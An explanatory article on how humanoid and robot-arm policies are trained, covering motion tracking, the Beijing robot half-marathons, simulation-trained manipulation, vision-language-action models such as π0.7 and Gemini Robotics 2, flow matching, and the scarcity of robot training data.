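A reward for speed and balance teaches a robot to walk, but it gives little guidance on how to kneel or reach for a low shelf, so researchers use recordings of people for these movements. In whole-body motion tracking, the policy receives the next part of a recorded movement and is rewarded for keeping the robot's body close to it. One term in the *OmniXtreme* teacher's reward is 0.5 × exp(−e²/0.3²), where e is the error in the torso's position in metres. This term is 0.5 when there is no error and 0.18 when the error is 30 centimetres. Small errors reduce the reward only slightly, so the robot can depart a little from the recording when it needs to keep its balance.

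The recorded movement must first fit the robot, whose legs may be shorter than the dancer's. Matching only the joint angles can make the feet slide across the floor. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) describes a correction that takes contact forces into account and removes the sliding. Policies trained on the corrected movements had a median error of 86 millimetres in overall body position, compared with 106 without the correction. A second measure of position error hardly changed, at around 30 millimetres.

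In early 2025, researchers typically trained one policy for each movement. ASAP's robots copied famous athletes' signature moves, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's jumping goal celebration, but each move needed its own training. By November 2025, NVIDIA had trained a single policy, SONIC, on about 700 hours of recorded human movement. *Humanoid-GPT* (2026) combines many simulation-trained expert policies into one general policy. On a real G1 it performed four dances that were not in its training data, about as accurately as in simulation.

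*MimicAll* (2026) extends the idea to different bodies, using one policy for 4,096 variants of 16 humanoid families. In thirty-second tests, the policy tracked the movement 98.3% of the time on bodies from its training set and 93.5% on new variants of the same families. This could save a manufacturer from training a new policy whenever it lengthens a robot's leg, but the variants were simulated, and testing the policy on even a few physical versions would be harder.

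*Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that a real G1 completed 60 of 70 trials without falling, across 14 movements that included kneeling, standing up and handling objects. One fall in every seven attempts would be far too many in a warehouse. The papers use different movements and definitions of success, so their percentages can't be used to determine which policy is best.

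Training on more recordings doesn't always help. *LIMMT* (2026) found that policies trained on a carefully chosen 10% of the available movements did at least as well as policies trained on all of them, including on a real G1. The difference was largest for dancing, where policies trained on everything lost their balance more often. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* used only about 3.5 hours of recordings. Once a policy has a few hours of good examples, it can get the rest of its practice in simulation, which is why walking needs so little real robot data.

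### The Beijing half-marathons

Since 2025, Beijing's Yizhuang district has held an annual half-marathon in which humanoids run 21.1 kilometres by road alongside human runners. The race tests a learned gait for far longer than a laboratory trial does.

| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams entered | 20 | 102 to 105 |
| Teams finishing | 6 | 47 |
| Winning time | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s |
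| Teams running autonomously | none | 42 |

The 2026 winner was Lightning, a robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor. It averaged 25 kilometres an hour, compared with 8 for the previous winner, and beat the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds. 聯合新聞網's *北京機器人半馬賽 百餘隊競速* (2026) reports that 47 of 102 teams finished. The share of teams that finished rose from 30% to about 46%, so more than half still did not finish. 세계일보's *50분 만에 21km 주파… 인간 세계기록 넘어선 中 마라톤 로봇* reports 105 teams, 42 running autonomously and 63 by remote control.

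In this race, the operator of a remote-controlled robot only steers it. An onboard controller handles balance in both the remote-controlled and autonomous categories, because nobody could direct more than twenty joints by hand at that speed. An official told The Straits Times that every robot in 2025 was remotely controlled (*China's humanoid robot race showcases robotics strides*, 2026). To encourage autonomy in 2026, the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. This decided the race, because it raised a remote-controlled Lightning's time from 48 minutes 19 seconds to about 57 minutes 59 seconds. On the unadjusted times, the autonomous winner was only about 4% slower than the same model with a person steering.

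There seems to be no official count of falls at the Beijing race in 2025 or 2026. Some robots broke a leg or came apart in 2025, 聯合新聞網 reports. Falls were less common in 2026, according to 任 (2026) in *影／北京觀眾驚呼「今年機器人跑真快！」 去年冠軍進化神速*. Still, one robot fell flat at the start that year, as the Associated Press reported in *A Humanoid Robot Sprints to Victory in Beijing* (2026), and others tripped on kerbs, overheated or ran off course until people rescued them.

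A Lightning robot also hit a barricade near the finish and needed help to get up. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) says this was the winner, but The Straits Times identifies it as the remote-controlled robot with tag 001. The Straits Times is more likely to be right, since several teams entered robots named Lightning and its account details that robot's start, crash and finish.

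The faster times did not come from better training alone. Honor's engineers pointed to Lightning's 95-centimetre legs and liquid cooling, and teams could change batteries during the race. Tiangong Ultra, the 2025 champion, got new joints and liquid cooling before the 2026 race, which it ran autonomously in about 1 hour 15 minutes.

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, the best time for 100 metres was 9.32 seconds, down from 21.50 a year earlier. 新京报's *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？* (2026) describes how Tiangong Omni, the winner of a 400-metre race, leaned low into the bends with its arms held forward, a running style it had learned in simulation. To keep the robots in their lanes, teams instead mapped the stadium in advance, and sensors on each robot's head located it on the map to within centimetres. The year before, most robots had followed the white lines by camera and often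 strayed. Warehouses can also be mapped, but a map made in advance won't show where pallets and people have moved.

Stopping remained difficult. Organisers put crash mats at the end of the 100-metre track, and Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reports that one robot ran the distance in 9.39 seconds, then lost its balance and crashed.

### Why hands are harder

A walking robot makes contact mainly through two stiff feet, on a floor that doesn't move. A hand may touch an object at a dozen points, some sliding and some rolling, and the object moves in response. Small errors in the simulated contact forces can therefore change where the object goes, and the error in its position grows as the fingers keep pushing.

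Friction illustrates why randomisation helps less here. Suppose two fingers squeeze a half-kilogram cup from opposite sides. Gravity pulls it down with about 4.9 newtons, and the friction at each finger can be at most the squeezing force times the coefficient of friction. If that coefficient is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the cup is wet and the coefficient is 0.25, each must press with at least 9.8. A policy trained across both conditions can squeeze hard every time, which works for a steel cup but crushes a paper one. A walking policy can take cautious steps on an unknown floor and can often recover from a slip with the next step, but adjusting the grip doesn't help once the cup has fallen.

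Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. A rigid tote has six degrees of freedom, but a towel can fold almost anywhere, so the simulator has to model how it stretches, bends and sticks to itself. Doing this for thousands of copies is slow, and these properties vary from towel to towel.

Tasks that rely on cameras are harder to simulate accurately. A robot can walk on fairly even ground using only joint and balance sensors, which are easy to simulate. To pick up a glass, it has to see where the glass is, so the simulator must reproduce reflections, shadows and camera blur well enough for the policy to work with real camera images. The same reward function can also be used to train walking on many surfaces, while each new manual task may need its own reward function and simulated objects.

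*HuGo* (2026) separates some of these problems by using a motion-capture system for observations, so the real robot doesn't have to interpret camera images. A language model writes code that directs a G1 through object-handling tasks, while SONIC controls the body. On the real robot, the best program for one task succeeded in 93.3% of 15 trials and the best program for another in 66.7%, close to their results in simulation. Some other programs did worse than in simulation, mainly because contact behaved differently and the real robot was less reliable at following small movement commands, such as those needed to line up with a box.

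### Manipulation trained in simulation

In 2019, OpenAI applied the same simulation approach to a five-fingered robot hand, training it to solve a Rubik's cube. A conventional algorithm chose the moves, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning carried them out. Training began with narrow ranges for the simulated physical parameters, and the system widened them automatically as the policy improved. On the real hand, the policy succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that needed 15 turns and 20% of the time on the hardest, which needed 26. The cube had built-in sensors to measure the angles of its faces. The demonstration was impressive, but training took about 13,000 years of simulated experience for one object. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021.

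Most general-purpose manipulation policies since then have used simulation alongside real recordings. Kadam and Parsa report that NVIDIA's GR00T N1 was trained on 780,000 simulated trajectories and the more recent Qwen-VLA on 7.2 million. Many researchers have assumed that some real robot data is essential.

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, challenges that assumption. Its policy, MolmoBot, learned only from simulation, by imitation rather than trial and error. Scripted planners with access to the exact position of every simulated object produced 1.7 million demonstrations of picking up objects, moving them and opening doors and drawers. The planners served much like a privileged teacher in walking, and the policy learned to copy them from camera images. The simulator varied lighting, surface textures, friction and camera position.

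MolmoBot was then tested against π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data. Each model controlled a real arm in 120 attempts to pick up and place objects, across four settings at two institutions. MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of its attempts and π0.5 in 39.2%. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to move rigid objects on a table from simulation alone.

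MolmoBot's 40-point advantage over π0.5 is weaker evidence that simulated data is better than real data, because the two models differ in design as well as training. The researchers also trained a model with the design of π0, π0.5's predecessor, on their simulated data, and it succeeded 46.5% of the time. It did much better than the original π0, but with 120 trials each, its small lead over π0.5 could be due to chance. Most of MolmoBot's advantage appeared only with the new design.

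The results also suggest that making simulations bigger has limited benefits. More demonstrations improved picking both in simulation and on the real robot. More types of object helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real robot, and more simulated houses made little difference in either setting.

Doors were much harder. A version trained only to open them succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts, but in nine trials on real doors it grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice. The drop is large, although hardware faults interfered and nine trials are too few for a precise rate. The project also left out soft objects and tasks that depend on sustained contact, because its simulator couldn't reproduce them accurately enough.

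*Zero-HLM* (2026) reports a similar success on a humanoid, which must keep its balance while it handles things. The method reconstructs a real scene in simulation, generates whole-body demonstrations there and trains policies only on those demonstrations. The policies worked on the real robot in a range of scene layouts. The method still needs an accurate reconstruction of the scene, which is much easier to make for a room of rigid furniture than for a basket of laundry. *MolmoB0T* suggests using simulation for whatever it can reproduce well and real recordings for the rest, but says reliable deployment may still need data from the place where the robot will work.

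## Turning an instruction into movement

A robot that can pick up most objects still needs a way to follow a request for a particular one. SayCan could only choose from a fixed list of skills, whereas a vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs movements directly, so in principle a person can ask it for anything. In practice, a VLA has to compute those movements fast enough to control an arm that is already moving, and it does best on requests that resemble its training examples.

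### Movements written as text

Google's RT-2 (2023) turned a vision-language model into a robot policy with very few changes. A vision-language model already takes an image and a question and outputs text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Google's researchers divided every quantity in a movement, such as how far forward the gripper should move, into 256 steps and assigned a token to each step. If the gripper could move up to 5 centimetres forward or back, each step would be about 0.4 millimetres. Eight tokens made one movement: three for position, three for rotation, one for the gripper and one for whether to stop.

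According to Kadam and Parsa, the training data combined about 130,000 robot recordings from an earlier Google project with questions and answers about web images. The web data helped the robot follow a wider range of instructions. When someone asked for the extinct animal, it picked up a toy dinosaur, although no demonstration had used those words. But the researchers reported that the web data gave the robot no new movements. It could use a familiar grasp on an unfamiliar object, but it could not learn to fold a towel from text and pictures of towels.

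Physical Intelligence found something similar when it trained versions of π0.5, its 2025 model, with different kinds of data left out. Data from other robots and other rooms was important for success in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data. Kadam and Parsa report that its effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

Generating movements as text tokens was also slow. The largest RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and ran in a data centre, where it produced one to three movements a second. A language model outputs tokens one after another, so a two-armed robot with seven values per arm would need 700 tokens a second to make 50 movements a second. Researchers later found ways to compress a sequence of movements into far fewer tokens, but most leading models now generate movements as continuous numbers.

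### From camera images to an action chunk

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, is a good example of a current VLA. It has about 5 billion parameters (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). Some 4 billion are in Gemma 3, a vision-language model that Google had already trained, and another 860 million are in the action expert, a smaller network that generates the movements.

Up to four cameras supply images: one at the front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear. Each camera can also supply a few earlier frames, taken a second apart, which help the robot keep track of what it has already done. The software converts the images, the instruction and the joint positions into lists of numbers, and the vision-language model processes them together. The action expert uses the results to produce a chunk of 50 movements, each usually a target angle for every joint. A simple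 controller, like the one used in walking, turns these targets into motor torques.

The action expert starts training with random weights, and its early errors could damage what the vision-language model learned from the web. Physical Intelligence therefore prevents the expert's errors from changing that model during training. The vision-language model learns from compressed movement tokens instead. After training, the robot moves using only the expert's output.

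### Flow matching

The simplest way to train an action expert, minimising its average squared error on the demonstrations, works badly when people do the same task in different ways. Suppose a box stands between the gripper and a tote, and half of the demonstrators go around it on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0, which sends the gripper into the box.

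Flow matching, which Physical Intelligence has used since its first model, π0, avoids this by starting with random noise and gradually turning it into one of the possible movements. For each training example, the software takes a real action a from a demonstration, draws random noise e and picks a number τ between 0 and 1. It then mixes them:

x = τa + (1 − τ)e

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the real action. As τ rises, x moves from e to a in a straight line, at the constant velocity a − e. The network v receives the mixture, τ and the observation o, and training minimises the average of

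‖ v(x, τ, o) − (a − e) ‖²

If the demonstrator went right (a = 1), the noise was 0.3 and τ was 0.5, then x is 0.65 and the correct answer is 0.7. In a real model, a is a whole chunk. A chunk of 50 movements, each with 14 joint values, is a list of 700 numbers.

When the robot runs, there is no recorded action to aim for. The software starts from noise at τ = 0 and repeats the update

x ← x + δ × v(x, τ, o)

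where δ is the size of each step in τ. π0.7 takes five steps, so δ is 0.2.

A mixture could have come from more than one demonstration, so the network's best prediction is the average of a − e over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely each is. If the box is in the way, the noise is drawn from a standard bell curve and the network is perfectly trained, a starting value of 0.3 becomes 0.24, 0.20, 0.20, 0.43 and finally 1.00. In the early steps both routes are almost equally likely, so x drifts towards the middle. As τ rises, a positive x becomes much more likely to have come from a right-hand demonstration, and the last two steps take it to 1. A starting value of −0.3 would end at −1. The software generates all 50 movements together, so they follow the same route around the box.

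### Moving while the model computes

Kadam and Parsa report that π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. At 50 movements a second, each movement lasts 20 milliseconds, so the robot needs about four movements left to carry out while it computes the next chunk. If it finishes one chunk before it starts computing the next, it will pause at the end of every chunk.

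The robot can avoid the pause by computing the next chunk while it carries out the current one. But flow matching starts from new noise each time, so the new chunk may take a different route. If the old chunk was taking the gripper to the left of the box and the new one takes it to the right, the arm will jerk sideways at the switch and may hit the box.

Real-time chunking, which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, joins the two chunks without a jump in the robot's path. Suppose the robot has carried out 25 of its 50 movements when it starts computing again. It will carry out movements 26 to 29 before the result arrives, so the software keeps those four unchanged as the start of the new chunk. It then generates the other 46 to continue from those four, using the rest of the old chunk as a guide, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. The robot switches to the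 new chunk at the fifth movement.

The original method worked on existing models without retraining, but π0.7 is trained with simulated delays of up to 12 movements, or 240 milliseconds. On an H100 data-centre processor, its actual computing time ranges from 38 milliseconds, or about two movements, to 127 milliseconds, or just under seven, when every extra input is switched on.

Real-time chunking hides the delay but doesn't make the robot react any faster. π0.7 carries out 15 or 25 movements between computations. With 25, if a tote starts to slip just after the cameras take their images, the next images come half a second later, and the new chunk may take another 127 milliseconds to compute. That is long enough for the tote to fall from any ordinary shelf to the floor. A person would start tightening their grip much sooner.

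### One network or several

Kadam and Parsa count π0 as a single network, because its action expert is part of the same transformer as the vision-language model and uses that model's results at every layer. The expert can therefore draw on any detail in the images, but the robot has to run the whole network for every chunk of actions.

NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a humanoid model from 2025, divides the work between a slow network and a fast one. The slow one, a vision-language model, runs ten times a second and passes a list of numbers to the fast one, an action network that supplies 120 movements a second. NVIDIA trained the two together, so the numbers suit the action network, but a person can't read them to find out what went wrong when the robot fails. Google split its first Gemini Robotics model, also from 2025, in a similar way. It ran the larger network in a data centre and a small decoder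 on the robot, with a total delay of about a quarter of a second.

In a planner-plus-controller design, engineers usually train the two parts separately and connect them through something a person can inspect:

π(A | o) = π_low(A | I, q, z) × π_high(z | I, ℓ)

Here I stands for the images, q for the joint positions and ℓ for the person's instruction. The planner, π_high, turns the instruction into an intermediate command z, which could be a short text, a path drawn on the camera image or a walking direction. The controller, π_low, receives z but not the original instruction. A supervisor can read and correct z, and the planner can take a second to run while the controller keeps the arm moving. But the controller has to fill in anything that z leaves out. Ai and colleagues give the example of "open the fridge door", which doesn't specify how to grasp the handle.

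On a humanoid, a separate controller also means that balance doesn't have to wait for the VLA. In *CLIFT* (2026), the VLA is a small Gemini Robotics model that outputs target angles for the arms and hands, along with a walking speed and a heading. A controller trained by reinforcement learning converts these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright. The VLA plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and replans only when that time is up. The controller can respond at once if someone pushes the robot, but if someone moves the cup the robot is reaching for, the arm may continue towards the old position for up to 1.6 seconds.

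### Using predicted images

Some models also predict what the robot's cameras will show. GR-2 (2024) learned to generate video from 38 million web clips before it learned any robot movements. Its developers hoped that predicting how a scene changes would teach it some physics. VLA-JEPA predicts a compressed description of future frames, so its training doesn't reward it for reproducing details such as the pattern on a curtain. Kadam and Parsa call models that predict future observations and actions together "world-action models".

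π0.7 gets its predictions from a separate image-generating model with 14 billion parameters. The image model takes the current camera images and a short instruction, such as "open the air fryer", and produces a picture of what each camera should show once the robot has done it. Physical Intelligence calls this a world model, although it predicts the result of following an instruction, not of a particular movement. π0.7 then has to find movements that lead from the current images to the target images, which is easier than working from words alone. It was so much easier in training that the researchers supplied target images in only a quarter of the examples, which also left π0.7 able to work without them.

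The target images helped most when an instruction went against the training data. Physical Intelligence had recorded robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but never the other way. A VLA trained on such data can ignore the instruction and repeat what was usually done in that kitchen, and this can go unnoticed until someone asks for something else. The company's earlier models did badly when asked to move food from the microwave to the fridge. π0.7 did much better, but only with the target images. The images made little difference on simple new tasks such as wiping a pair of headphones.

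Generating the images also requires a lot of computing. One set takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 data-centre processors, and the software makes a new set at least every four seconds. π0.7 runs on another H100, so the full system uses at least five. Three robots might share the image model by taking turns. A humanoid couldn't carry this equipment, so it would need a fast, reliable connection to it.

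### Unfamiliar tasks and an unfamiliar robot

π0.7's training data came from many kinds of robot, in laboratories and in real homes. It also included videos of people doing tasks, filmed from their own viewpoint, and material from the web. Unusually, the researchers kept failed demonstrations and recordings of earlier policies, including the mistakes. They labelled each recording with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and marked the parts where the robot made an error. When the robot runs, the software asks for a quality of 5, no mistakes and a fast time.

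The labels had a large effect. Ai and colleagues trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry recordings, and on all of them. With labels, performance kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell, whereas without labels, adding the worse recordings could lower performance. Similarly, a carefully chosen tenth of the available movements can be enough to train a whole-body controller.

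The researchers tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, giving it three to six instructions in sequence. It followed significantly more instructions than the company's two previous models. It also did simple tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected data, such as scooping rice into a cooker and pressing the plunger on a French press. Success rates were often above 90% on tasks from the training data but between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

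The most striking of those combinations was folding shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. Physical Intelligence had collected its shirt-folding data on much smaller, lighter arms, mostly with the gripper tilted. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better. With the help of target images, it succeeded in 80% of attempts.

For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators tried the same task on the same arms. They averaged 375 hours of practice at controlling robots, but none had folded a shirt with these arms before, and they had no warm-up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task on average, against 85.6% for the policy. (The researchers describe 30 human attempts, three per person, but no number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so there is probably a small counting error.) The policy's success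 rate was effectively equal to the operators', which is impressive given that it had no demonstrations of the task on those arms. But the operators would probably have improved after an hour of practice, and most people can fold a shirt with their own hands nearly every time.

Longer tasks were harder. When the researchers asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person coached it one short command at a time, telling it to pick up the potato or open the fryer, for example. The researchers then trained a planner on the coaching sessions. With the planner supplying the steps, the robot did about as well as it had with a live coach.

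### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. It controls the whole body of Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, whereas the previous version controlled only a humanoid's upper body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the robot being asked to put a watering can into a green bin on a low shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

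A separate planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, breaks longer jobs into steps, passes them to the VLA and checks whether each step worked. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it uses live video to catch failures as they happen, whereas the earlier version used still images. If the planner detects a failure, the robot can retry the step without waiting for a person.

DeepMind's success rates vary widely between tasks. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the rates for picking things up and screwing in a bulb, and eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* gives those for insertion and sealing a bag.

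| Task | Robot and hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object from a shelf | Apollo 2, Inspire hands | 76.3% |
| Pick up an object from a table | Apollo 2, Inspire hands | 68.4% |
| Pick up an object from the floor | Apollo 2, Inspire hands | 45.7% |
| Insert a part precisely | Franka Duo arms, two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Seal a ziplock bag | Apollo 2, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | 40% |
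| Screw in a light bulb | Apollo 2, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | 36% |

At these rates, a robot tidying a room would pick up fewer than half of the things on the floor at the first attempt. Reaching the floor means bending the whole body while keeping balance, which may be why it was harder than reaching a shelf. DeepMind says in a chart caption, quoted by eesel AI, that "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging". eesel AI concludes that more degrees of freedom led to worse results on fine work, but the figures don't establish this, because the gripper and the five-fingered hands did different tasks, and a plastic bag is much harder to handle than a rigid part.

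DeepMind's claim that it can adapt a model to a new robot with fewer than 200 examples applies to a smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, and to robots with two arms. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), as the amount of data per task increased, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on a robot called the SO101 and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a Dexmate robot. The previous version reached 6.7% and 33.3% on the same robots, so adaptation has become much more efficient. But the new version still failed almost half the time on the SO101 and a quarter of the time on the Dexmate. The SO101 percentages match one and then eight successes in 15 attempts, so that test may have been small. The company lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many degrees of freedom as weaknesses of this model, and humanoids with five-fingered hands are robots of that kind.

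On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5. Two days later, Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a model for everyday multi-step software tasks, and *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model* (Kumari, 2026) lists its uses as coding, research, data analysis and writing. Despite the similar name, it is not a robot model or the successor to Gemini Robotics 2.5.

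Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claims "human-level dexterity" with 22-degree-of-freedom hands. The previous version, released a little over three months earlier, sealed a bag in 40% of attempts. The published results are more modest. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, gives success rates 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's in laboratory tests. If those gains are relative, a task that succeeded 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time. Apollo 2 robots working with car parts at several Mercedes-Benz factories in Europe succeeded 96% of the time. At one part a minute, they would fail about every 25 minutes. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that eliminating the remaining 4% of failures would be difficult. Parada said developers have to choose between robots that are highly accurate at particular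 jobs and robots that can do many.

### What counts as a new task

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* claims that the model can do tasks "even if it hasn't been trained on them before", but gives no success rate for such tasks. The claim is ambiguous because a task can be new in several ways. For a robot trained to move grey totes, the new element could be a blue tote, a different warehouse, a different pair of arms, or an instruction to fetch "the thing the parts came in". A tote with a latched lid is more demanding if no robot in the data has ever opened one, because the robot needs a movement it has never practised.

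The evidence of generalization is strongest for unfamiliar objects, rooms and wording. RT-2 could already handle some of these in 2023, and π0.7 handles many more. The shirt-folding result goes further, but the training data contained many examples of shirt-folding and, separately, of the UR5e doing other tasks, so only the combination was new. Being able to combine them is still very useful, because recording shirt-folding on heavy industrial arms is slow and difficult.

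Even a model's developers have difficulty knowing whether a task is new to it. After a long search of π0.7's training data, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related data from a public collection recorded with another kind of arm. None of this data shows a robot loading a sweet potato, but the air fryer wasn't completely new to the model. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that π0.7 may be "remixing" skills from other situations, and argue that this is what generalisation consists of. That view is reasonable for household chores, most of which combine grasping, opening, pouring and wiping. Remixing gives less reason to expect success with a movement that appears nowhere in the data.

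An experiment with π0.7 supports the remixing explanation. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot training data made the model much worse at new tasks, while removing a random fifth did much less harm. If π0.7 had learned general physical skill from the amount of practice alone, both cuts should have done about the same harm.

Coaching makes the results harder to interpret. A coached robot has to find the air fryer's handle and pull it, but the person decides what to do next and notices when a step has failed. The success rate measures how well the robot follows short instructions, and is weak evidence of whether it could work out the task alone. Coaching also takes up to five minutes of a person's time per chore. The trained planner can replace the coach, but only after someone has coached the robot through the task several times. This is easier than teleoperation, since talking needs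 no special equipment or skill, but it is still training for a particular task.

Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind also ran these tests themselves, on tasks they chose, though Physical Intelligence usefully kept recordings from its generalisation tests out of the training data. Outsiders' results can be much lower. π0.5 failed in most of its attempts when the Allen Institute for AI compared it with MolmoBot, but that test was not neutral either, because the institute was promoting MolmoBot as its own rival model.

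## Collecting the data that skilled hands need

The tests of π0.7 suggest that a robot's range of skills depends heavily on how varied its training data is. Developers of language models could download most of the data they needed because people had spent decades putting text online for others to read, but almost nobody had a reason to record how their fingers moved during tasks such as opening a jar.

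Text also suits language models because they output words and can learn from words. A robot policy has to output movements, and a video of someone opening a jar doesn't contain them. It shows the jar from one side, often with some of the fingers hidden behind it. It doesn't show how hard the person squeezed, since two people could use very different amounts of force and look the same. Physical work depends on messy details such as friction, and robots have very little data about them, as Goldberg and Euchner (2026) discuss in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

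Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. But in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he writes that recovering precise finger movements from a flat image is extremely difficult and that he doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Robot developers therefore have to produce most of their own data.

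### Five ways to record a movement

NVIDIA describes the training data for its GR00T N1 model as a pyramid, with web data and human video at the base, synthetic data in the middle, and recordings from real robots at the top. Data near the top is scarcer but fits the robot's body better.

Teleoperation produces the data that best fits the robot, because it records the camera images and the position of every motor on the kind of robot that will use the policy. It is slow, because it occupies a robot and an operator in real time. "Every eight hours of work gives you just eight more hours of data," Goldberg said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). For one model, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi recorded 338 hours of taking Lego apart and 400 hours of folding towels, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026). Because operators can't feel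 what the robot is touching and see it with a delay, they also tend to move slowly, and a policy that copies them will be slow too.

Hand-held grippers let people record training data without a robot. The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI, a two-fingered gripper with a camera. A person does the task with it, and software works out where the gripper went and when it closed. A robot arm with a similar gripper can then follow the same path. People can carry these devices almost anywhere, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes over 100,000 hours of recordings from homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoor spaces. Labelling that much by hand would have taken too long, so Xiaomi cut the recordings into short clips and had a vision-language model describe how the grippers and objects moved in each. Labelling the whole collection this way took about two weeks.

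Data from hand-held devices fits a robot less well than data from teleoperation. A person can reach round a cupboard door at an angle that a robot's elbow can't manage, and a two-fingered gripper doesn't record how five fingers work together to hold an object. Xiaomi therefore gave its model a second round of training on about 10,000 hours of recordings, more than 7,200 of them from its own robots. It expressed every arm movement relative to the gripper's current position, so that "forward" meant the same thing on a robot as on a hand-held device.

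A camera on a worker's head is simpler still and leaves both hands free. Understanding AI, a technology newsletter, describes a cleaning service whose cleaners wore baseball caps with cameras under the brims. The company planned to sell the recordings to robotics firms. Such video shows human fingers from roughly the position of a humanoid's head camera, but it contains no robot movements. Some models get around this by learning their own compressed code for what changes as a video plays. Kadam and Parsa explain that a small decoder then turns this code into movements for a particular robot.

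Developers can also generate video of a robot doing things that nobody filmed. NVIDIA used such clips, which it calls "neural trajectories", to train GR00T N1. They require computing time instead of paid workers, but software still has to estimate the movements, and a clip can look right even if the grip it shows would not hold a real cup. Simulated training has a similar problem with physical contact.

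Finally, a robot can record its own attempts. These recordings match its hardware exactly and don't require an operator the whole time, though someone has to clear up after failures. Physical Intelligence trained π*0.6, which preceded π0.7, partly on such attempts. The method works best once a robot succeeds some of the time, because a robot that never gets the lid off a jar records no examples of how to do it.

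### How much data there is

Developers describe their datasets in different units, and some give no figure at all, as Kadam and Parsa complain. RT-1, an early Google model, trained on about 130,000 recordings, which would total about 360 hours if each lasted ten seconds and 2,200 if each lasted a minute. Hours are available for some of the best-known models, and the last column of the table converts them into years of continuous recording.

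| Model | Main source of the data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Teleoperated robots | about 10,000 | 1.1 |
| LingBot-VLA | Robot recordings | about 20,000 | 2.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Video from a person's viewpoint | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Hand-held grippers | over 100,000 | 11 |
| GEN-0 | Devices worn or held by people | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 | Devices worn or held by people | over 500,000 | 57 |

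The first three figures come from Kadam and Parsa. GEN-0 and GEN-1 are models from Generalist, an American robotics company. The largest totals are the developers' own claims, but Generalist's are consistent with each other. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, the company would have had about 490,000 hours by April 2026, when it announced GEN-1 and claimed half a million.

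Outside researchers have far less data. Understanding AI reports that the largest open dataset of robots doing tasks, ABC-130K, has 3,500 hours, less than 1% of Generalist's total. Pooling different kinds of data helps a little. *RoboHarness* (2026) counts 6,369 hours across the five kinds combined for a model called OpenWAM-α, including 1,442 hours of human video.

Even so, robot datasets have grown very fast. Karl Pertsch, who helped organise a large shared one, said in IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the largest research datasets held a few tens of hours around 2023. That seems low, given RT-1's 130,000 recordings, but even if the true figure was a few thousand hours, the increase since then is enormous.

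### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's article, a longer version of his August 2025 editorial in Science Robotics, argues that robot datasets are tiny compared with those behind chatbots. His argument has five steps:

1. Take the text and images that developers use to train a large vision-language model.
2. Work out how long a person would need to read or view them all. Goldberg's answer is about 100,000 years.
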